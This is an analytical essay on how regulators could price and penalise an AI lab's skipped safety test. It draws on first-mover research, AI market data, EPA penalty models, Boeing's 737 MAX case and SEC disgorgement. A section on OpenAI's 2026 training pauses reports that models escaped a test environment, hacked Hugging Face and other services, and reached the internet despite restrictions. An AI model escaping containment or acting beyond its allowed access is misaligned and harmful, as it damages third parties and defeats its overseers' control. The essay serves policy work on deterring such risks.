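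Sometimes stopping a release would harm users too much. Trade-secret law has an alternative for such cases. Under section 2(b) of the uniform act, reproduced in Full Court Press' *Section 2. Injunctive Relief*, a court can in exceptional circumstances let a company keep using a stolen secret if it pays a reasonable royalty for a limited time. Similarly, if hospitals already depended on an untested model and there was no sign of serious danger, a regulator could leave it running and take the lab's profits from it until the overdue test was complete.

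## How much being first is worth in frontier AI

A gain-based fine and a temporary stop both aim to cancel a head start, so the right amount for the fine or length for the stop depends on what the head start was worth. The hypothetical lab gained $200 million by releasing a model four weeks early, or $2 billion if those weeks decided who led the market, but both figures are invented. Research on other industries suggests that being first often brings no lasting lead, and many AI customers move to new models within months. But companies rarely drop an AI supplier altogether, and a small lead could grow if labs use their best models to develop the next ones.

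### What pioneers gained in other industries

Much of the research on moving first builds on Montgomery and Lieberman's *First Movers Advantages* (1988). They identified three sources of advantage, which the bank Julius Baer lists as technological leadership, "pre-emption of assets" and "buyer switching costs". An AI lab that releases first might have the better model for a while, secure scarce chips and researchers before its rivals, and win customers who build their software around its model.

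Montgomery and Lieberman also listed the advantages of coming later. A late entrant can benefit from the pioneer's investments without paying for them, wait to see what works and what customers want, and use newer technology that the pioneer is slow to adopt. Lieberman has since become "arguably the field's loudest skeptic", according to the UCLA Anderson Review.

Many early studies found that pioneers held about 30 percent of their markets, well ahead of late entrants. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected survivorship bias, because the main databases covered only surviving companies. The databases also relied on self-reports, and in one of them 52 percent of businesses called themselves pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead used books and articles, many written while each market was developing, to find the first company to sell each product. They then compared these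 pioneers with the early leaders, the companies with the largest share when the market began to grow quickly.

| Across 36 product categories | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share, counting failures as zero | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

The surviving pioneers had an average market share of 19 percent, so leaving out the failures explains about half of the gap between 10 and 30 percent. Golder and Tellis attribute the rest mainly to companies that earlier studies had wrongly identified as pioneers. For example, 3M was selling an office copier in 1950. Xerox, which is famous as the pioneer, entered the market nine years later, when it already had about 30 manufacturers.

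Pioneers typically led for five years in the categories that began after the Second World War. The average was 12 years because a few kept the lead much longer. These results probably overstate how well pioneers do, since Golder and Tellis deliberately included some famous pioneers and some markets with unusually stable leaders.

*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* found that pioneers had lower market shares and higher failure rates in categories where later versions of a product were much better than the first. Pioneers also did worse where customers cared more about quality. Both conditions seem to fit AI models. A follower can also win by choosing a better market position. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) gives the example of freeze-dried coffee, where Maxwell House's Maxim was first but Nestlé's Taster's Choice overtook it.

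We can't use this research to estimate the value of a month's lead in AI, because the early leaders in post-war markets entered an average of five years after the pioneers, while skipping a safety test saves weeks. Golder and Tellis also measured market share rather than profit, and a pioneer that eventually failed may have earned a lot while it had no competitors. They suggest that companies may still rush to be first because even a small chance of dominating a market can be worth a great deal.

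### How often the lead changes hands in AI

The best public data on competition between AI models comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines OpenRouter's records with data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and measures usage in tokens, the small pieces of text that labs bill for.

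Technical leads have become shorter. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and then GPT-4 each had the highest score on a combined index of benchmarks for roughly a year. From about April 2024, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI replaced one another at the top more often, usually by smaller margins.

Usage also shifted quickly between companies. Anthropic's share on OpenRouter peaked at 50 percent in early 2025, Google's rose to just above 40 percent by the middle of the year, and xAI took share from both after it released a cheap coding model in August. The ten most popular models in December 2025 had about 60 percent of usage, up from about 30 percent in September and zero in February, when none of them had been released.

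If a model is expected to lead for three months, releasing it a month early extends that to four, a third longer, as long as rivals keep to their own schedules. But in December 2025, 90 percent of tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less on the benchmark index, while the best model scored above 0.7. Many customers evidently don't need the best model or won't pay for it.

Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years, an average drop of about 25 percent a month. A lab that releases a model of a given ability a month late may therefore face much cheaper competition. But labs seldom respond to a rival by cutting the price of a model already on sale. In a given week, only 1.8 percent of prices changed for closed models, which customers can use only on terms the developer sets. Most of the fall in the price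 of a given ability came from new models.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, put further pressure on prices. They cost 87 to 90 percent less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, and a version of the study that Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis wrote for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* gives a similar figure. Even so, open models' share of usage on OpenRouter rose only from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December. Customers were evidently willing to pay for something the benchmarks did not measure.

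### Where the early sales come from

A new model's sales overstate what a head start is worth, because many replace sales of the same lab's older model. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose. Demirer and colleagues saw little effect on use of rival models in the weeks around the launch. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to attract new usage rather than displace existing models.

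Suppose a lab skips a test and releases a new model four weeks early. It sells $100 million of the model in those weeks, but $80 million comes from customers who would otherwise have paid the same price for its old model, so the head start adds only $20 million in sales. If half of that $80 million came from customers who would otherwise have switched to a rival's newer model for those four weeks, the head start adds $60 million. A head start can therefore be worth more to a lab that is about to fall behind than to one that is well ahead.

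Fradkin's earlier analysis of the OpenRouter data, *Demand for LLMs* (2025), suggests that a company that releases a model late can recover quickly. Fradkin studied three launches and found that usage jumped and then settled within a few weeks, even when the company had not been known for leading models. Customers also did not always choose the strongest model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost more than twice as much per input token as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored 60 percent on a coding benchmark to Gemini's 73, but it remained more popular in the weeks after Gemini's release. Habit, better integration with coding tools, or qualities the benchmark did not measure could explain this.

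OpenRouter's data probably overstate how readily customers switch. The service is designed to make switching easy, its users are disproportionately young technology firms, and nearly half of recent usage was for programming. The data also exclude people who use ChatGPT and similar apps directly, and the data end in December 2025.

### Why customers stay

Large companies change AI providers much less often. According to figures cited in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), 11 percent of enterprise teams changed providers in a year, while 66 percent moved to a newer model from a provider they already used. If 11 percent of customers left every year, a lab would still have 70 percent of them after three years.

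That would make even a few extra customers valuable. The average enterprise in these figures spends about $7 million a year on language models. A lab that wins half of that budget and keeps half of the revenue as profit earns $1.75 million a year from the customer. If 11 percent of customers leave each year, the lab can expect a profit of about $4.7 million per customer over three years. The hypothetical lab would need only about 26 of them to earn the $120 million that the example attributed to people who signed up early and stayed.

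Yet the same source reports that OpenAI's share of enterprise spending on language models fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent and Google's from 7 to 21 percent. Companies often start buying from a second lab without dropping the first, so a lab can keep a customer and still lose most of that customer's new spending.

In a growing market, loyal customers protect a lab's lead only if they also give it their new business. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate that enterprise spending on direct access to models rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. A lab that started with half the market and kept all of that revenue, but won no new spending, would have ended with 21 percent.

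The Azure data suggest that winning a firm's main contract matters more than being one of its several suppliers. In mid-2025, about half of the firms used a single model in a given month. Most of the others put more than 90 percent of their usage into one model and seemed only to be experimenting with the rest. These figures can't show how readily firms would switch to a rival lab, because they count models rather than labs, and nearly all the popular models on Azure then came from OpenAI.

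Particular uses of AI are also more concentrated than the market as a whole. On a standard index of market concentration, which runs from 0 to 10,000 for a monopoly, translation scored nearly 8,000. Programming scored between 3,000 and 5,000, about the same as a market with two or three equal firms. A lab that is first with a very good coding model may win most of a profitable market, even if it doesn't hold that share for long.

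### When a lead could grow

Only a few companies can compete at the frontier, because training a leading model requires data, expertise and enormous computing power. Demirer and colleagues counted 10 developers of closed models on OpenRouter in both April and December 2025, although the number of open-model developers grew. These barriers protect the leading labs from newcomers, but they don't stop an established rival from overtaking the lab in first place.

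Early success could widen a lab's lead if it brings in money that the lab spends on more computing power. Golder and Tellis attribute early leaders' success to their willingness to commit large resources, not to being first. A head start may help a lab raise money, but a rival with rich owners can arrive later and outspend it. A lab short of computing power may also be unable to serve all the customers its early release attracts.

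The more important possibility is that labs use AI to speed up AI research. If AI helps every lab equally, a one-month lead remains one month but represents more progress. Suppose two labs follow the same path a month apart, and AI eventually makes both four times as fast. The leader is then ahead by what used to be four months' work, but its rival still matches each of the leader's models a month later.

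For a lead to compound in time, being ahead must itself make the leader faster than its rival. Let L be the lead in months, k the extra progress a leader makes each month for every month it is ahead, and c the share of the gap that its rival closes each month by copying methods, hiring staff or learning from released models. The lead changes each month by

(k − c) × L

If k is 10 percent and c is 5 percent, a one-month lead grows to about 1.8 months after a year. If c is 15 percent, the lead shrinks to about 0.5 months. Outsiders can't easily observe either rate, and both could change. For example, a lab that stops publishing its methods lowers c, and a rival with equally good research models lowers k.

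The changes of leadership in 2024 and 2025 suggest that rivals were closing gaps at least as fast as leaders could widen them. These changes are weaker evidence about later years, because AI systems could do less of the research at the time. Usage figures may also not show a growing lead if a lab keeps its best model for its own researchers.

Only a test required before internal use, like annawang's proposed waiting period, would slow a lead that compounds through research. Skipping such a test could therefore be worth much more than skipping one that only delays sales.

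### How much time a skipped test saves

A four-week test may delay a release by less than four weeks, because the lab can write documentation, prepare its servers and brief customers while evaluators work. If those jobs take two weeks, skipping the test brings the release forward by only two weeks. If they take four, skipping it saves the lab no time, only the cost of the test.

Skipping the test can also save the time a lab would have spent fixing any problems the test found. Suppose a two-week test has a 20 percent chance of revealing a problem that takes 60 days to fix. The expected delay is 14 days for the test plus 12 days for the fix, so skipping the test saves an average of 26 days. The labs that expect bad results gain the most, even though their models most need the test.

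The test lengths described earlier range from about a week in recent practice to the EU code's 20 business days and annawang's 90 days. A month is therefore a reasonable unit for valuing a head start, although the head start would often be shorter under current practice.

### What OpenAI's pauses cost

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI deliberately delayed some of its work after its models escaped a controlled test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was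 also delaying the release of Astra, a new model that it thought might pose critical cybersecurity risks.

OpenAI paused training a second time after an AI agent in a training run reached the public internet on September 20 despite the company's restrictions. According to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026), this showed that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had been insufficient. The second pause was broader than the first, and IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that it covered training, evaluation and any use of tools by the company's most capable models. Work resumed on October 1 after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

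The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, close to the four-week head start in the hypothetical case, but none of the accounts identifies customers, sales or funding that OpenAI lost because of either pause. OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not put a figure on the cost or separate the effects of the pause from those of the engineering work.

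The pauses may still have cost OpenAI money. During the August pause, other research and work on customer products continued (Fortune, 2026), so OpenAI could keep selling its existing models. Any loss would come later, if a new model arrived late and customers had moved to a rival in the meantime. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, noted that the company had shifted resources towards safety, which may have made the delay more useful than simply waiting. A later fall in sales could also reflect the hacking incident, which might have put customers off whether or not OpenAI paused.

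Rivals are a poor comparison group for estimating the cost of OpenAI's delay. Anthropic said in August that following the safeguards in its own 186-page report would not require it to pause work on its most capable models. But Anthropic and Meta had reported similar escapes in internal tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had built a monitoring tool similar to OpenAI's. If Anthropic's precautions slowed it down too, comparing it with OpenAI would understate the cost of the delay.

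OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system needed about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitored, and it would not bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the monitored activity used half of the computing power in a six-month training run, and the lab couldn't get any more, monitoring would make the run 10 percent longer. The added time, about 18 days, is longer than the August pause. A permanent safety requirement can therefore tempt a lab to cut corners more than a single test does, because it slows every new model.

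OpenAI evidently thought that pausing would do it less harm than carrying on, given the danger of another incident and the damage to its reputation. The pause shows that a leading lab will sometimes accept a delay of a few weeks without a court order, but not that it would do so when nobody outside the lab knows about the danger, which is when a penalty matters most.

### A range for one month's lead

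There is no direct measurement of the value of a month's lead, so it has to be estimated from the size of the market. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar estimated in excessreturnspod's *Full Transcript* that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. Some of that goes to companies that build applications on top of the models. In the enterprise figures for 2025, applications accounted for $19 billion of the $37 billion spent, so a rough guess is that half of all spending, or about $4.6 billion a month, goes to the labs and their computing suppliers.

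The extra profit from a month's lead is then

monthly spending × extra market share × months it lasts × profit margin

The calculation assumes a 50 percent margin after the cost of running the models, and leaves out market growth and interest.

| Case | Extra market share | How long it lasts | Extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 percentage point | 1 month | $23 million |
| Middle | 1.3 percentage points | 1 year | $360 million |
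| High | 5 percentage points | 2 years | $2.75 billion |

The low case assumes that customers switch as easily as they do on OpenRouter and that most early sales replace the lab's own older model. The middle case uses Anthropic's average gain in share of enterprise spending between 2024 and 2025, which was about 1.3 points a month, or 16 points in total. Crediting the whole monthly gain to a one-month lead is generous, since Anthropic may have gained customers for many other reasons. The high case assumes that a lab wins several large groups of customers during its lead and that they stay. All three cases concern a leading lab, and a small one would probably gain less from sales.

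The results also depend on the market estimate. The Atlanta Fed (2026) used a survey of firms to estimate that private US employers would invest about $280 billion in AI in 2026. That figure covers more than purchases of generative AI, but using it as the base would multiply each result by about two and a half, raising the middle case to roughly $900 million.

A lead that compounds would be worth far more than any of these amounts. Suppose the prize for a lasting lead were $1 trillion, well below the multi-trillion-dollar valuations that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly seeking. If a month raised a lab's chance of winning that prize by 0.1 percentage points, the month would be worth $1 billion. If it raised the chance by a full point, it would be worth $10 billion, more than three times the high case. There is no good evidence for the size of the prize or the change in the odds, but a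 lab that believed these numbers would find ordinary estimates of lost sales almost irrelevant.

A reasonable range for the sales value of one month's lead is therefore about $20 million to $3 billion, with a few hundred million dollars as a plausible middle. At a 25 percent detection probability, the break-even fine would run from about $90 million to $11 billion, and a one-percentage-point better chance at the trillion-dollar prize would add $40 billion. Sales records could eventually help a court choose a figure within the sales value range. They would help little with the $40 billion, because a lab can improve its chance of winning and still lose.

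## Calculating the gain from a head start: US environmental penalties and the Boeing 737 MAX

One month's lead in AI could be worth from about $20 million to $3 billion in sales, a range far too wide for a court to use. But American officials have had to estimate a violator's gain before. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has done so since 1978, and in 2021 the Justice Department did it for Boeing, which had deceived the aviation regulator about its 737 MAX airliner. In both settings, officials could estimate the costs a company had saved by breaking the rules. The sales it had won were much harder to measure, and extra sales would make up most of an AI lab's gain from skipping a test.

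### How the EPA prices a delay

A factory that installs a required filter ten years late still has to pay for the filter, but it has the use of that money for ten years and avoids ten years of running costs. In 1984 the EPA adopted a general policy that a civil penalty should at least remove this gain, and it issued a computer model called BEN to calculate it. According to the agency's notice in the Federal Register (2005), BEN compares what a company would have paid by complying on time with what it paid by complying late.

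Atkinson works through the example of a plant that broke the rules from 2000 to 2010 and then spent $1 million to comply:

1. **The cost of complying on time.** An index of construction costs rose from 396.8 to 560.3 over the decade, so the same equipment would have cost about $708,000 in 2000.
2. **The cost of complying late.** The plant would have needed only about $426,000 in 2000 to have $1 million in 2010, if the money grew at the cost of capital, the return that a company's lenders and shareholders expect. This averaged about 9 percent a year.
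3. **The difference.** Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a gain of about $282,000 in 2000.
4. **The gain carried forward.** At the same cost of capital, $282,000 grows to about $662,000 by 2010.

The plant had $708,000 in 2000 that it should have spent on equipment. By 2010 that money had grown to about $1.66 million, so the plant could pay the $1 million and keep the rest. If C is the cost of complying late, I₀ and I₁ are the price index at the start and end of the delay, r is the cost of capital and t is the number of years, the gain is

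C × [(I₀/I₁) × (1 + r)^t − 1]

Officials can run BEN with little more than cost estimates and a few dates. The EPA uses it mainly to negotiate settlements. If a case goes to trial, a financial expert does the calculation, because the other side can't cross-examine a computer model. The agency also uses a rule of thumb that a company gains 5 percent a year, compounded, on the delayed cost. For the plant in the example, that gives about $629,000, close to BEN's figure.

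BEN assumes that the company would have had the same revenue if it had complied. For the hypothetical AI lab, BEN would therefore leave out the $190 million earned from early sales and customers who stayed, which is nearly all of the gain. If the lab ran its $10 million evaluation four weeks late, BEN would count only the return on $10 million for four weeks, or about $73,000 at 10 percent a year. If the lab never ran the evaluation, BEN would count the $10 million and the return on it.

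### Three estimates for one smelter

Even saved costs can be hard to estimate. In 2002 the EPA set new limits on hazardous air pollution from copper smelters and gave existing plants until June 2005 to comply. ASARCO, which ran a smelter in Hayden, Arizona, claimed that its plant could not emit enough pollution for the limits to apply. EPA investigators concluded in 2011 that the smelter had been violating the limits since 2005. In a 2015 settlement, ASARCO agreed to make changes that would cost an estimated $150 million, pay a $4.5 million penalty and spend $9 million on projects such as paving a local road and dealing with lead paint in nearby towns. It finished the work at the smelter in August 2019.

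Atkinson gives three estimates of what ASARCO gained from the delay:

| Method | Period | Cost of complying | Gain before penalties | Gain after $13.5 million in penalties and projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% rule of thumb | 2005 to 2019 | $150 million | $147 million | $133.5 million |
| BEN, with dates from the court case | 2011 to 2015 | $150 million | $32.6 million | $19.1 million |
| BEN, with the actual dates and cost | 2005 to 2019 | $229 million | Up to $185 million | Up to $171.5 million |

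Atkinson's detailed calculation shows that the middle estimate, $32.6 million, is ASARCO's gain before its fine and covers only September 2011 to November 2015. The introduction instead presents it as the profit ASARCO kept after the fine, compared with obeying the law in 2005. Complying in 2011 would have cost $142.7 million, while ASARCO would have needed only $118.3 million at that time to have $150 million in 2015. Atkinson carries the $24.4 million difference forward to 2015 to get $32.6 million, although the printed figures give a result closer to $31 million.

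The highest estimate is an upper limit because it treats all of ASARCO's spending as if it came at the end, when the company actually spread it over 2015 to 2019. But the total should clearly include the first six years of the violation, so the true gain was probably well above $32.6 million.

The settlement was too small on any of these estimates, equal to about 41 percent of the lowest and 7 percent of the highest. Atkinson calculated that the law allowed a penalty of about $139 million for the period up to the settlement, and perhaps $275 million if the EPA had counted every day until 2019.

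An AI regulator would establish the dates more easily, since a release is public and the law would say how long the test had to last. But its estimate of compliance costs could be as unreliable as the EPA's. The EPA estimates these costs in consultation with the violator, and the estimate for ASARCO was about a third below what the company eventually spent.

### What large polluters paid

ASARCO's case is one of 845 Clean Air Act cases that Atkinson studied. The EPA took all of them to court, with complaints filed by 2019, and they involved fixed sources of pollution such as power plants and refineries. For each case, Atkinson estimated the violator's gain with BEN's four steps and subtracted what it paid in penalties and environmental projects. In 36 percent of cases, the gain was larger than the payments.

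Small violators often paid many times what they had gained. Once the gain passed about $706,000, the expected penalty no longer covered it, and nearly all the largest violations were profitable. Among the quarter of cases with the highest compliance costs, the median gain was 6.3 times the penalty. Among the top 5 percent, it was 16.7 times. Across all 845 cases, companies gained $4.15 billion and paid $961 million, so penalties would have had to be 4.3 times as large to remove the gains. (Atkinson's introduction says fivefold.)

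That multiple covers only violators the EPA caught. If it caught half of all violations, the break-even rule would require penalties 8.6 times as large.

Two simplifications affect these results in opposite directions. Atkinson had no record of when each violation began, so the study counts from the date the EPA referred the case to the Justice Department. Because the violations started earlier, the study probably understates the gains. But Atkinson's formula leaves out tax, while BEN uses after-tax figures. If companies could have deducted all their compliance costs at a tax rate of 40 percent, the total gain would fall to about $2.5 billion, still 2.6 times what they paid. Companies would have broken even overall only if the EPA had overestimated compliance costs about fivefold.

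The law allowed much larger penalties than companies paid. By 2023 the EPA could seek up to $101,439 a day for each violation, or about $37 million a year. No company in the study paid more than $24 million, including environmental projects. Penalties may have stayed low partly because the amount the EPA adds for seriousness doesn't grow with the company's gain. For example, it adds $15,000 for a violation that lasts a year, whether the company saved $10,000 or $10 million.

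Atkinson's main explanation is that officials have limited resources and want the pollution to stop. When the EPA settled a profitable case, the cut in two major pollutants was worth an average of $67 million to $346 million a year to society. A company that faces a much larger penalty is more likely to fight it in court and keep polluting in the meantime. An AI regulator could face a similar choice if a lab offered to run its overdue test immediately in return for a small fine. Accepting might be sensible in that case, but other labs would learn that the penalty for skipping a test is small.

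### When a violation brings in extra sales

In 2003 the EPA drafted a paper on "illegal competitive advantage", its term for gains that go beyond saved costs. The paper described four kinds of case:

- The violator gains market share.
- It sells a product or service that the law prohibits.
- It starts building or operating before the government approves.
- It operates at a higher capacity than it should.

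The EPA Science Advisory Board panel that reviewed the paper found these categories unhelpful. A larger market share may be hard to trace to the violation, and it is worth nothing to a company unless it raises profits. The panel preferred to ask whether the violation had increased the company's sales. If it had not, BEN would work; otherwise, officials would need to estimate from the facts of the case how much the company's profit had risen.

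A company that operates before approval is the closest match to a lab that releases a model before finishing its test. The panel's example is a company that starts six months early in a market that typically takes a year to penetrate fully. It did not give sales figures, but suppose sales rise steadily to $10 million a month over the first year and then stay there:

| Period | Sales after an early start | Sales after a legal start | Extra sales |
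|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before approval | $15 million | $0 | $15 million |
| First six months after approval | $45 million | $15 million | $30 million |
| Next six months | $60 million | $45 million | $15 million |
| Each later six months | $60 million | $60 million | $0 |

The extra sales come to $60 million, equal to six months of sales at the full rate. Only a quarter of those extra sales occur before approval, so a penalty that counted only the illegal period would miss most of the gain. The panel accepted that the effect could last until the company would have reached full sales anyway. It was much more sceptical of longer effects, and thought claims linking a head start to a permanent change in market share were "likely to be too speculative to withstand scrutiny".

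This limit matters more for AI if customers rarely change suppliers. On the OpenRouter marketplace, usage settled within weeks of a launch, so a short cut-off would capture most of the extra sales. But businesses that rarely switch could still be paying the lab years later. The lab's records of when those customers joined and how long they stayed might make a longer effect less speculative than the panel feared, though it would still be unclear how many would have joined four weeks later anyway.

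The panel also explained why saved costs can overstate a gain. Suppose a factory avoids a filter that costs $2 per unit, and it sells 100 units instead of the 60 it would have sold with the filter. It avoids $200 in costs but gains less than that. It saves $120 on the first 60 units, and it must earn less than $2 on each of the other 40, because otherwise it would have paid for the filter and made them anyway.

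This reasoning applies only if the factory could have made the extra sales legally at a higher cost. A lab could not legally have sold an untested model at any cost, so its gain includes all the profit from the sales that the early release added.

The violator's gain is even harder to estimate in markets with only a few large sellers. In some standard economic models of such markets, saved costs overstate the gain, and in another they understate it. The panel could not recommend one model for every industry, and it warned that an estimate based on any of them would be controversial and harder to defend in court. It advised the EPA to attempt these estimates only when the profits on extra sales were substantial. Frontier AI has few leading labs, so experts for the two sides would probably disagree about how rivals would have responded to a later release.

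The panel suggested a simpler method for cases where a violation might bring lasting customers. In its example, a company breaks pollution limits to fill an unexpectedly large order from a valued customer, whose later business it could lose by refusing. Instead of estimating all those future profits, the EPA could estimate what it would have cost the company to fill the order legally with enough notice.

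That shortcut would work for an AI lab only if the lab could have avoided the delay by spending more. It might, for example, have reserved evaluators in advance or hired more of them. But if the law requires that evaluators have 20 business days with the finished model, spending more would not have made the model ready for sale four weeks sooner.

The EPA never turned this part of its policy into a formula. In August 2005, less than two weeks before the panel's report, it announced in the Federal Register that a computer model for these gains was not feasible and that it would issue no formal guidance for the time being. It would continue to pursue them case by case.

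### Expected gain or realised gain

The panel did not settle whether a penalty should depend on what the company expected to gain when it broke the rule or on what it actually gained. It gave the example of a company that illegally develops a wetland for a business that then fails. The realised gain is zero, although the company presumably broke the law because it expected a profit. If the business does better than expected, the realised gain is larger than the expected gain.

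Most members of the panel could think of cases where using the expected gain would be fairer or deter better, but they could not find a general rule. They warned officials not to choose a method simply because it gave the largest or smallest penalty.

The choice between expected and realised gain matters much more in a race for a single prize. Suppose leading the market is worth $20 billion, and skipping a test raises a lab's chance of leading from 30 to 35 percent. The expected gain is 5 percent of $20 billion, or $1 billion. The realised gain is the full $20 billion if skipping the test decided the race and nothing if it didn't, and a court may be unable to tell which, even after the race is over.

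If the lab loses, it has gained nothing from the head start. If it wins, it would probably have won anyway, because skipping the test raised its chance of winning only from 30% to 35%. A court that asked whether the violation more likely than not decided the race would therefore answer no and find no realised gain. A court that took the whole $20 billion from every winner it caught would take too much. If detection were certain, the lab's expected payment would be $7 billion (35% of $20 billion), seven times its expected gain of $1 billion.

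A $1 billion penalty that applies whether the lab wins or loses would equal the expected gain from cutting corners. That would be enough if detection were certain, and the court could multiply the penalty to account for a lower chance of detection. The regulator could also impose it soon after the release, before anyone knew who had won. But a winner that paid $1 billion would keep the other $19 billion, which could look like letting a company profit from its own wrongdoing. A loser would pay $1 billion despite gaining nothing. The expected gain is therefore a better basis for a deterrent fine than for disgorgement.

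BEN already uses an expected gain in one respect, because it calculates an ordinary return on the money a violator should have spent, whether the company invested that money well or lost it. For a business venture, the panel suggested looking at any plan that managers had used to justify the decision to executives or the board. Officials could also use the average profit from similar ventures, or the insurance premiums a company avoided if the violation reduced its risk.

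For an AI lab, internal plans are the most promising of these, because few ventures are comparable with a frontier model and no insurance premium obviously corresponds to a better chance of leading the market. A board paper comparing two release dates might contain the estimate a regulator needs. But a lab that expected a regulator to use such papers might stop writing them, just as DuPont's staff learned to be careful about what they wrote down.

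### What the Boeing penalty counted

Boeing's case was closer to AI testing, because the company misled a safety regulator and benefited commercially from the regulator's decision. The Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of January 2021 describes how two Boeing technical pilots deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that was deciding how much training pilots would need for the 737 MAX. The two men hid information about MCAS, part of the plane's flight-control system, and the FAA approved a level of training without knowing the full facts. One MAX crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

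Under the agreement, prosecutors would drop a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States if Boeing met certain conditions for three years. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion in total:

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million |
| Compensation for airlines | $1.77 billion |
| Compensation for the crash victims' families and other beneficiaries | $500 million |

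Only the criminal penalty, less than a tenth of the total, was based on an estimate of Boeing's gain. Under federal sentencing guidelines, prosecutors had to start from that gain, which the agreement puts at $243.6 million, "representing Boeing's cost-savings". Boeing itself estimated that training in full-flight simulators would have cost this much. The guidelines allowed a fine of one to two times that amount, and Boeing paid the minimum.

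The agreement does not show how Boeing reached its figure or add a return on the saved money, as BEN would. It also leaves out any extra sales Boeing made because airlines expected to spend less on training. In a court brief, the Justice Department (2024) quoted Boeing's admission that the scheme was partly meant to make the MAX "a more attractive" choice for airlines. Some of those airlines might otherwise have bought from Boeing's main rival, Airbus.

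No public estimate exists of how many sales depended on the training decision, but if Boeing made a profit of $8 million on each aircraft, just 31 extra sales would have been worth more than the entire saving on training. To count the extra sales, prosecutors would have had to show what airlines would have bought if the FAA had required simulator sessions. A court would need the same kind of evidence about an AI lab's early customers.

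In the 2024 brief, prosecutors said they had counted the gain they could prove beyond a reasonable doubt. They applied the same standard to the harm, and did not believe they could prove at a criminal trial that the deception caused the crashes or the grounding of the fleet. A judge had ruled in 2022 that Boeing's conspiracy directly harmed the victims' families, but he applied a lower standard of proof and considered evidence a jury could not have heard. Prosecutors therefore based the fine on the saved training costs.

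Leaving out part of the gain also lowers the maximum fine, because federal law sets that maximum at twice the gain or loss that prosecutors can prove. Let m be the share of the true gain, G, that they prove. The largest gain-based fine is then 2mG, and with a detection probability of q it offsets the gain only if

q ≥ 1/(2m)

If prosecutors prove three-quarters of the gain, the authorities must catch at least two-thirds of violations. If prosecutors prove less than half, even catching every violation is not enough. Suppose prosecutors could prove the hypothetical lab's $10 million saving and its $70 million from earlier sales, but not the $120 million from customers who stayed. The largest fine would be $160 million, and the lab would keep at least $40 million of its $200 million gain.

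Boeing eventually paid twice the original estimate. In May 2024 the Justice Department found that the company had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July, but a judge rejected the deal in December. The Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), signed that May, raised the total criminal penalty to $487.2 million. Boeing received credit for its earlier payment, so it owed another $243.6 million. It also agreed to pay $444.5 million more to the victims' families and invest at least $455 million in compliance, quality and safety.

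The court dismissed the charge in November 2025. An appeals court rejected the families' challenges in March 2026 and refused to reconsider in May, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The higher penalty was still based on the $243.6 million that Boeing had estimated for simulator training, with nothing added for aircraft sales.

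## What securities regulators recover through disgorgement

Prosecutors left aircraft sales out of Boeing's fine partly because they had to prove its gain beyond a reasonable doubt. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sues in civil court, it needs only a reasonable estimate of the defendant's gain, and courts resolve unclear evidence against the defendant. Under that rule, an AI regulator could count far more of a lab's early sales. But the SEC often has a market price to work from, and the Supreme Court has limited what the agency can recover.

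### Who pays for an uncertain estimate

The rule comes from *SEC v. First City Financial*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1989. Investors who acquire more than 5 percent of a listed company must disclose it, and at the time they had ten days. First City built up a stake in Ashland Oil, missed the deadline and kept buying. Other investors didn't know that a possible takeover bidder was buying, so the shares stayed cheaper than they would have been. The court upheld an order to disgorge about $2.7 million, First City's profit on the shares it bought after the deadline.

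First City objected that other things could have moved the price. The court replied that the SEC needed only a reasonable approximation of the profits causally connected to the violation. The defendant could then try to show that the figure was wrong, but it bore the risk of uncertainty because its own conduct had created it.

The case resembles a skipped safety test more than most securities fraud does, because First City failed to act by a deadline and profited from what it could do in the meantime.

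The rule also partly addresses Polinsky and Shavell's warning that even a small underestimate leaves the violator with a profit. Suppose the customers who joined the hypothetical lab during its four-week head start eventually bring in $300 million of profit, including $120 million from people who would otherwise have chosen a rival. A regulator could start from $300 million and require the lab to prove that the other $180 million would have come anyway. If the lab can prove only $150 million, it pays the remaining $150 million, which is $30 million more than it gained from the head start. If the regulator instead had to identify the customers who would have gone elsewhere, it would probably recover too little.

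### Why insider trading is the easy case

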